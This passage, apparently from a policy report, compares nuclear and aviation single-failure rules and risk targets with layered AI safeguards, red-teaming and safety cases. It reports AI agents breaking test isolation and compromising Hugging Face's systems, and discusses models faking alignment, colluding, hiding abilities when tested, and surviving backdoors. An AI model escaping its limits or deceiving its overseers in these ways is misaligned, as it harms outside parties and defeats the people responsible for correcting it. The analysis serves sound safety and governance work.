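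- **Change the list of accidents.** Engineers would estimate how often each sequence of failures happens and stop analysing those that are rare enough, provided that the combined frequency of everything they left out was small. They could also add sequences that the existing list had missed.
- **Relax redundancy where it matters little.** Plants would rank their systems by importance to safety and could have fewer backups in the less important ones.
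- **Replace the criterion with reliability targets.** Each safety function would need a stated reliability. Functions that respond to frequent events would need more backups, or more varied ones, than functions that respond to rare events.

The main argument for change was that redundancy reduced risk much more in some systems than in others. When the NRC's staff removed redundant equipment from their risk models, the frequency of core damage rose greatly for some systems and hardly at all for others, with effects varying by two orders of magnitude.

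Suppose, for example, that two cooling trains each fail on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs them, and that both fail together on about 0.11% because some failures have a shared cause. If the plant needs the system once in 1,000 years, removing one train adds about nine core damage accidents per million years. If it needs the system once in 100,000 years, removing the train adds about 0.09. The core damage guideline allows 100 per million years from all causes. The single-failure criterion requires the second train in both cases.

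The advisory committee agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose a replacement, and wanted the NRC to find out first whether the benefits would justify the work. It also pointed out that no one had defined what would count as breaking a reliability target. A pump that meets a target of one failure in 1,000 starts still has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 tests, so an inspector who saw one failure could not conclude that the owner had broken the rule. Checking whether a second pump exists is much easier.

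The Commission told the staff to consult more widely. *Update of the Risk-Informed Regulation Implementation Plan* (Reyes, 2006) reports that the Commission approved a public notice on 22 March 2006. In the notice, the NRC asked which of the four options it should consider, and whether to pursue the change separately or as part of a proposed new set of licensing rules called Part 53. The NRC did not adopt a general replacement for the criterion in its existing rules.

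### Part 53 and the proposals of 2026

The NRC approved Part 53 on 25 March 2026, 20 years after that notice. It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Developers can choose it instead of the older rules, which remain in force.

Part 53 gives risk assessment a larger role. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants propose their own risk measures and the levels they intend to meet. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that the rule therefore does not clearly define "safe enough". The Institute expects most applicants to use established benchmarks, because inventing new ones would make approval less certain. The 1986 health goals are not binding under Part 53 either, although the NRC still refers to them.

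Part 53 appears to keep a looser single-failure requirement. The Breakthrough Institute reports that the final rule retains "limits on reliance on single features". Under the NRC's 2024 proposal, no single engineered feature, human action or programme should be relied on alone to meet the safety criteria. Such a limit requires more than one kind of protection, but it does not require engineers to recalculate with each pump or valve removed in turn.

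The Breakthrough Institute considers even this too strict for reactors with strong inherent safety, because it can require extra layers that barely change the risk. But estimates that the risk is already low are least certain for designs with no operating history. The NRC's 2006 notice describes defence in depth as its way of compensating for that kind of uncertainty.

The older rules may also change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It would let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria within their applications, without requesting a separate exemption. Those criteria include the single-failure requirements, so a developer could presumably use this route to argue that its design does not need a particular backup.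 The NRC would review the justification as it does now.

The proposal would also sort initial faults by frequency and let applicants analyse the rarer ones less conservatively. This resembles the 2005 option of changing the list of accidents, but it uses the frequency of the initial fault rather than that of the whole sequence of failures. The NRC chose the simpler measure because calculating the frequency of sequences would usually take a full risk assessment, which the older rules do not require of every applicant.

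The overhaul had apparently not become final by late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a different measure as the first major change to reactor rules completed under the 2025 executive order that prompted both measures.

### The double requirement for large aircraft

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards covers the systems and equipment of large aircraft. The manufacturer must consider the effects of each function failing or operating when it should not, and classify them by severity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised the section in August 2024 in a rule called *System Safety Assessments*. The probabilities below come from the accompanying guidance.

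| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Can one failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | About one in 100,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury or death for a few people | About one in 10 million | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About one in a billion | No |

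A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which engineers read as about one in a billion per flight hour, and it must not result from a single failure. Even if a manufacturer could prove that a part would fail only once in a trillion hours, it would still have to prevent that failure from destroying the aircraft. In its guidance, the FAA had long told manufacturers to assume that any single failure will occur, whatever its probability. The 2024 rule added the ban to section 25.1309 itself, as European regulators had already done in their own version of the regulation.

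The figure of one in a billion came from accident records. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit applies to each condition, so an aircraft with many more than 100 could exceed the original allowance even if each condition met the limit.

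Manufacturers cannot confirm such a low rate by testing, so they calculate it from the failure rates of components and an analysis of how failures combine. European guidance treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, two computers with the same software fault may not count as two independent layers.

The 2024 rule also covers hidden failures, such as a broken backup that nobody notices until the main system fails. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, three further conditions apply. Adding another layer of protection must be impractical. The chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than one in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of the catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour.

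These illustrative combinations all have the same overall probability of one in a billion per flight hour, assuming that another layer would be impractical:

| Chance that the hidden fault is present | Chance of the other failure per flight hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Passes |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | Does not pass, because the hidden fault is too common |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Does not pass, because the aircraft is too vulnerable once the fault is present |

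All three would meet a limit on total risk alone. The extra conditions ensure that an aircraft already flying with one fault still has reasonable protection, which a low average risk does not guarantee.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The ban on single failures applies only if the manufacturer recognises that the result could be catastrophic. Boeing did not recognise this for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on its 737 MAX. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

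The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Boeing had assumed that the pilots would quickly recognise the problem, pull the nose up and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved the tail. It had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted movement of the tail in a simulator, but had not simulated a false sensor reading, which would also set off other warnings and make the problem harder to understand.

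The rules allowed a single failure to cause a major condition. Because Boeing classified an MCAS malfunction as major, MCAS could depend on one sensor without breaking the single-failure rule.

On 29 October 2018, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crew eventually lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Other errors contributed, including poor maintenance before the first crash and pilots' manuals that omitted MCAS, but a false reading from one sensor started the sequence both times.

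The classification depended on how reliably pilots would respond. Suppose MCAS activated wrongly once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major condition, and one crew in 100 then lost control. The aircraft would crash from this cause once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to respond correctly. Boeing's simulator tests could not have established a failure rate that low.

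After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected the problem. The agency still had to decide how long to tolerate that risk. It ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

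The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also activates only once each time the aircraft pitches up too far, and never moves the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column. Two sensors are enough because MCAS does not have to keep working after one fails. Losing it is much less dangerous than having it push the nose down at the wrong time.

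### What each standard adds to the pair

Like Designs A and B in the AI example, two aircraft can each meet one standard and fail the other. In the first, a single part's failure would cause a catastrophe, and that part is estimated to fail once in 10 billion flight hours. This aircraft meets the risk target but fails the single-failure rule, so nothing else protects the passengers if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000. In the second, a catastrophe occurs only if two independent parts fail during the same one-hour flight, and each part fails once in 1,000 hours. This aircraft satisfies the single-failure rule, but its estimated rate of catastrophe is 1,000 times the limit.

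The single-failure rule guards against an overconfident estimate for any one part, and the risk target requires the backups to be good enough. In nuclear regulation, risk assessment identified combinations of failures, such as those that cause station blackout, that the single-failure criterion had not covered. It also showed where backups added little, but the NRC has been slow to remove requirements on that basis. Britain's grid operator goes further by using risk estimates to choose which losses its single-failure rule covers.

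The two standards share some assumptions, so they are not independent checks. Boeing's assumption about pilots relaxed both, exempting MCAS from the ban on single failures and raising the permitted probability of an unwanted activation by a factor of 10,000.

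## Applying a single-failure rule to AI safeguards

A developer can test AI safeguards much as a grid operator tests lines, by assuming each one fails in turn and checking whether the others keep harm within a limit. Unlike the operator, the developer has little physics to guide the choice of limit and may not notice a failure for months.

### The procedure

1. List the safeguards and whatever each one needs in order to work, such as another model, a data feed or a member of staff.
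2. Define failure for each safeguard. In a total failure it stops nothing. In a partial failure it has a gap, such as a language it handles badly. Estimate how long staff would take to notice.
3. Suppose that one safeguard fails, along with anything that depends on it.
4. Measure how much harm the remaining safeguards let through and compare it with a stated limit. Then restore the safeguard and remove the next.
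5. Set a deadline for real failures. By then, staff must either restore enough protection for the service to survive another failure, or stop the service.

Step 4 calls for red-teaming with the safeguard switched off, because multiplying the other safeguards' miss rates would assume that their misses are independent.

### Three safeguards, removed one at a time

The assistant described at the start has refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring. Suppose a malicious user would send it 1,000 dangerous requests a year if nobody intervened. The trained model fails to refuse 10% of them and the classifier misses 5%. If these misses are independent, 0.5% of the requests get an answer. Account monitoring doesn't block individual requests, but it gets the user banned after 50 dangerous requests on average, and identity checks stop the user from coming back. The company's limit is ten dangerous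 answers per malicious user per year after any one failure. These figures are illustrative.

| What has failed | Dangerous requests sent | Share answered | Dangerous answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 | Within the limit |
| Refusal training | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | Passes |
| Account monitoring | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | Passes |
| Classifier, if monitoring detects suspicious users by other means | 50 | 10% | 5 | Passes |
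| Classifier, if monitoring relies on its alerts | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | Does not pass |

The last two rows describe the same fault in two versions of the product. If account monitoring only counts the classifier's alerts, it detects nothing when the classifier fails, and the user can keep trying all year. The grid planners' test would reveal this problem because it also removes whatever the first failure would disconnect. The company could fix it by having a different model review a sample of past conversations, though this would take some extra computing and give users less privacy.

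With a limit of four dangerous answers, even the better version would fail.

### Partial and silent failures

An average miss rate can hide a partial failure. Suppose an engineer forgets to connect the classifier to a new app that carries 2% of the traffic. The share of dangerous requests that the classifier misses rises only from 5% to 6.9%, and staff may attribute the increase to chance. But an attacker who discovers the gap will send everything through the new app, where no classifier checks it. The company should therefore treat the gap as a total failure for anyone who can use it, and apply the limit to the least protected route.

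Safeguards can fail unnoticed for a long time. A commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another incident from the same report, in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

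A long outage leaves time for a second failure. Suppose each of three safeguards fails once a year on average, independently of the others. If staff notice and repair a failure within a day, the chance that one of the other two fails in the meantime is about 0.5%. If the repair takes eleven months, the chance is 84%. The aviation rule on hidden faults allows one to be present at most a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year.

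Developers can shorten these outages by regularly sending known dangerous test requests through every version of the product and checking that each safeguard responds. American grid planners are exempt from part of the P5 test for components that a control centre monitors, and a developer could reasonably earn a similar exemption for safeguards it tests this way.

### A deadline for repair

European grid operators typically give themselves 15 minutes to recover from a fault, but repairing an AI safeguard can take weeks, as the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the suspension.

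Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass.

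Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. A single-failure rule would have narrowed the dispute to whether the other safeguards kept harm within the limit when that one was bypassed. Testers could have tried to answer that question, but only if the two sides had first agreed on a limit.

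A company could avoid a full shutdown during a repair by refusing all questions on the affected subject or sending them to a weaker model. This is the nearest AI equivalent of load shedding. Some people with legitimate questions would lose the service for a while, but everyone else would keep it.

The deadline should depend on how quickly someone could exploit the gap. If a few answers would be enough to exploit it, the restriction has to begin automatically and almost at once.

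### What counts as one failure

AI safeguards can have shared causes of failure, just as two power lines can share a tower:

- **A base model.** If a company builds its classifier from the same model as its assistant, wording that misleads one may mislead the other.
- **Training data.** If both learned from the same list of dangerous topics, both may miss a topic that the list omits.
- **A supplier.** One outage or bad software update can disable every safeguard that runs on the same service.
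- **An assumption.** If the company designed all its safeguards with amateurs in mind, a trained chemist might get past each of them.

Suppose the refusal training and the classifier in the worked example share a base model, and the company counts that model as one element. The company must then assume both safeguards fail at once. Even with independent account monitoring, a malicious user would get 50 dangerous answers before being banned, five times the limit. To pass, the company would have to ban people after about ten dangerous requests, so it would wrongly ban more novelists and toxicologists.

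Using models from different suppliers only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure would be 33% if each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random. Models from the same supplier made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their suppliers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, programs written by different models also shared a mistake.

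These experiments measured wrong answers and faulty code, not how often a classifier and a refusal-trained model miss the same dangerous request. A developer would have to test that on its own pair. Until it does, it is safer to assume that two language models are not independent, and the developer should have to show otherwise, as aircraft manufacturers must in Europe.

A human reviewer gets tired and distracted in ways that a model does not, so the two should share fewer causes of failure. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calculates the effect for laboratory safety. If their errors are independent, a rested person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI system that spots 70% would together miss 6%. With a tired person who spots 50%, the pair would miss 15%. But if the person simply accepts the AI's verdict, the pair would miss 30%, compared with 20% for the rested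 person alone. Radpour considers this over-reliance the most dangerous case.

A safeguard that belongs to another organisation may be more independent still. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

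### Alignment methods that fail together

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in a different kind of safeguard, the alignment methods that developers use or propose for giving a model safe aims in the first place. They compared seven methods:

- **Human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
- **AI feedback.** Another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
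- **Weak-to-strong training.** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher.
- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger system.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
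- **Scientist AI.** This proposed system would explain and predict but would not pursue goals.

For each method, Dung and Mai asked whether seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Condition | Methods that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI (debate unclear) |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
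| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
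| Models behave dangerously in situations unlike their training | All except Scientist AI |

A developer can use this table to treat each condition as the contingency and see which methods would still work, which is a more useful test than removing one method at a time. If the developer relies on human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, five of the seven conditions threaten all three. If it adds representation engineering, only two conditions threaten all four. Only the last condition clearly threatens both debate and representation engineering. Dung and Mai recommend more research on that pair, though they know of no leading model that uses debate.

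The cheap methods share many weaknesses because they all adjust the same kind of model at the same stage, after it has learned most of its abilities. Only Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they are also the two methods that companies have the strongest commercial reasons not to use.

The comparison is a theoretical analysis, and some entries are debatable. Dung and Mai conclude in their text that extreme capabilities could defeat Scientist AI, but their table marks this as unclear. They also write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. A condition that could defeat a method also won't necessarily do so. Still, the general worry has some experimental support. Dung and Mai cite work in which human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training together failed to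 remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm a badly aligned model can do. A developer that adds monitoring may still prevent harm under some conditions in which all of its training methods fail.

### Attackers who cause the failures

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that intelligent adversaries undermine the case for many layers of safeguards. Unlike a storm hitting a power grid, an adversary can probe each layer and aim at its weakest point, so failures that would be unrelated in an accident happen together. A sufficiently capable attacker might get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case one very secure layer would be better. Researchers have already broken through layered AI safeguards.

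This objection weakens a risk estimate that assumes the safeguards fail independently. In the worked example, 0.5% is an average over ordinary dangerous requests, but an attacker who finds wording that defeats both the refusal training and the classifier gets an answer every time.

The objection has less force against the single-failure rule at first, because the rule already assumes that each safeguard will fail, whatever the cause. The attacker's skill matters after that first failure. A second independent failure within minutes is unlikely on a power grid, but an attacker who has beaten one safeguard will start on another straight away.

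The best reply is that each layer can delay an attacker and reveal the attack, which OscarD accepts as a reason to favour layers. Suppose a skilled team needs two weeks to defeat each of three safeguards and must get through one before it can start on the next. If the company notices the first breach within three days and repairs it in a week, the team loses access before it has beaten the second safeguard. If the company notices nothing, the three safeguards hold for six weeks, compared with two for a single safeguard. Layers therefore protect much better against an attacker when combined with detection and a repair deadline. A rule that checked only whether the service survives one failure would miss most of that benefit.

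A commenter from safety engineering on OscarD's post says that engineers usually use several barriers because even a good one can fail, and that this does not justify building weak ones. OscarD reasonably replies that a limited budget forces a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. A limit on harm after one failure helps with that choice, because a weak layer would not meet it if it were the only one left.

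A deeper objection applies when the adversary is the AI system itself. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* points out that engineers decide where to add redundancy from a detailed specification and a thorough understanding of how each part fails. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI system that founds and runs a company by itself, since its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Testers also could not safely reproduce the conditions in which the system would have the most power.

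The single-failure procedure is better suited to safeguards against weapons assistance than to containing an AI system more capable than the people overseeing it. Safeguards against weapons assistance have a narrower task, and testers can try them on the kind of request they will handle in use.

### Removing a premise from an argument

A developer can apply the same test to the claims in a safety case by supposing that one claim is false and checking whether the rest still support the conclusion.

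Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good case for applying a single-failure rule. It argues, through eight claims, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those with harmful aims of their own) is low. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed.

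If the first claim is false, much of the safety case still seems to remain. Anthropic gives four separate reasons for thinking that its models do not have severe hidden misalignment, including its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. It is less confident in the next layer, and its report rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" if a model did have unknown, pervasive misalignment.

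Outside reviewers had less confidence in what remains. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave the view of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and thought, based on unpublished examples, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

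METR's agreement therefore depends heavily on one premise. Without it, the case would rest on alignment evidence that the reviewers found inadequate and monitoring that they thought was weaker than it looked.

The remaining claims may also share an assumption with the first. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the results of alignment tests. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August report. A model that recognised a test could conceal both its abilities and its aims, so one false assumption could weaken the capability claim and part of the alignment claim together, just as the failure of one tower can take out both lines it carries.

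Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Most single-failure tests concern faults that may never happen, but the premise that a model's capabilities are limited is likely to fail eventually, because developers are trying to make their models more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. According to the August commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of that ability had also saturated, so they could no longer measure the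 remaining margin. Since a developer in this position can foresee losing the premise, it should decide in advance what evidence about alignment or monitoring could replace it. If a model becomes too capable for the premise to hold before that evidence exists, the developer should hold the model back.

### What the rule costs

The number of extra harmless requests a second safeguard blocks depends on how the developer combines it with the first. Suppose both safeguards are classifiers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

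| When the service blocks a request | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed after one classifier stops flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two classifiers flags it | 1% | 1.99% | 10% |
| Both of two classifiers flag it | 19% | 0.01% | 100% |
| At least two of three classifiers flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% | 19% |

If a service receives 100 million harmless requests a day, the first arrangement wrongly blocks about 2 million of them, compared with 1 million for a single classifier. The third blocks only about 30,000, but it needs 50% more computing than the first and lets through nearly three times as many dangerous requests. The second has two classifiers but fails if either one fails, so the number of safeguards does not show whether a service meets the rule. Correlated errors would change these figures and probably make the third arrangement less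 attractive.

Safeguards can also slow the service. Classifiers that run one after another add the sum of their delays, while those that run at the same time add only the delay of the slowest. Checking a complete answer before showing any of it makes the user wait longer than checking it as the model writes.

Testing also takes time before release. A developer with three safeguards needs four rounds of red-teaming, one with all of them working and one with each switched off in turn, and every shared cause of failure on the list adds another. The developer would have to repeat at least some of these rounds whenever it changed a safeguard or the model.

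When a safeguard failure forces a service to close, harmless users lose access too, as when one bypass led to everyone losing Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. A company that had a spare layer of safeguards, and could show that it worked on its own, would have had a stronger case for keeping the service open.

### Laws and company policies

Existing law comes closer to requiring an off switch than a backup. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, have not yet begun to apply. Under these rules, providers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup plans, but that wording does not require them to show that the system survives the loss of any one safeguard.

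The same Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume, so none includes the last step of the single-failure procedure. American state laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks.

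Developers endorse layered protection in general terms. Dung and Mai cite Google DeepMind's published approach to safety and an OpenAI statement, which both appeal to defence in depth. But no leading developer appears to have published a rule requiring its service to stay within a stated limit if any one safeguard fails. OpenAI's list of protections for GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes several layers but no commitment to such a test.

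A deadline for restoring a safeguard would also need a commitment to stop if the company missed it, and Anthropic has moved away from such commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, objected that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's unilateral promises to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

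Amodei has a point, since a rigid deadline could close a widely used service over a bypass that does little harm. But a company that waits until a failure happens to decide how long to tolerate it will be under commercial pressure. A company could keep some flexibility by committing in advance to restrict the affected subject first, and to close the service only if tests showed that harm still exceeded the limit.

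## Applying a risk target to an AI deployment

The single-failure procedure measures only what the safeguards let through. To apply a risk target, a developer must also estimate how many people try to cause the harm and how often the help they get leads to it, and both are harder to measure.

### From attempts to harm

Suppose a company fears that criminals will use its assistant to carry out cyberattacks that each cause more than $100 million in damage. It decides to tolerate one such attack in 100 years, or 0.01 a year. In its model, a criminal must make a serious attempt to get the assistant's help, get past the safeguards, and succeed in the attack. The company expects 1,000 serious attempts a year. It estimates that 1% get past the safeguards and that 1% of those lead to an attack this damaging. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.1 attacks a year, ten times the limit. These figures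 are illustrative.

The two percentages are guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those that cause the harm | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Harmful attacks a year | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

The result ranges from one attack in 1,000 years, a tenth of the limit, to ten attacks a year, 1,000 times the limit.

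These extremes would occur only if both guesses were wrong in the same direction. Analysts therefore often use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each factor at random from its plausible range, multiplies the factors and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each percentage has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the central guess, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then 90% of the results fall between 0.004 and 2.6 attacks a year. The average is about 0.7, seven times the central estimate, because the high results are much larger than the rest.

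The company must therefore decide in advance which figure to compare with the limit. To be 95% sure of meeting the limit of 0.01, it needs a central estimate of about 0.0004, which is 260 times lower than its current one. Better evidence would reduce this gap. If the company knew one of the percentages to within a factor of two, the top of the range would fall from 2.6 to about 1.1.

The share of attempts that get past the safeguards is the easiest factor to test, although the 3/*n* bound restricts what a red team can establish. Buhl and colleagues proposed a limit of one mass-casualty event in ten million years. In this example, that limit would allow only one attempt in 100 million to get past the safeguards, a rate no red team could confirm.

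### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this kind of calculation for nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, they calculated an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

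To estimate the probability of success, the team divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so modest improvements at each step compound. For example, if each of an attack's five steps succeeds half the time, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raised each step's success rate to 70%, about 17% of attempts would succeed.

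The team first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from published data and case studies. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. It measured difficulty with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

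For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, human experts provided the estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each factor, at five levels of difficulty, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their reasons. They discussed their disagreements in a workshop and revised their estimates. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human specialist checked its estimates for implausible values.

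In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss above the level without AI. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the modelled attacks were less harmful with AI. According to the simulated experts, current tools might mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also point to a flaw in the estimates. Suppose a ransom is usually $1 million but reaches $50 million in one case out of 20, so the average is $3.45 million. An estimator who overlooks the rare case will put the average at $1 million, and the risk will seem to fall by about 70% even though nothing has changed. The simulated experts made this kind of mistake when they gave narrower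 and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts', differing by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware scenario as a whole, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The results for the scenarios without human estimates could therefore be much too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

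A developer could not apply these models directly to a deployment, because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities. The developer would have to add the effect of the system's safeguards.

### The risk of a destructive worm

Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied a single threat in more depth for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The two most damaging examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, destroyed or locked data around the world in 2017 and cost roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both relied on a powerful, leaked attack tool that the US National Security Agency had built. Halstead and Righetti conclude that building such a tool, which they call an elite exploit, is the main obstacle for anyone who wants to release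 a worm.

Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, answered surveys between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents, who considered two scenarios for 2026. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build an elite exploit within three months, and anyone could download a model with that capability and no safeguards.

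| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With elite exploits from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti doubt the dollar figures. From 2009 to 2025, damage from worms that caused at least $1 billion each averaged about $1 billion a year. The respondents' estimates of damage without further AI progress were roughly ten times that. Their estimates of how much AI would multiply the risk were more consistent, at three to five times, but this is only modest evidence because there were few respondents and they disagreed widely.

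### Whether to split the question

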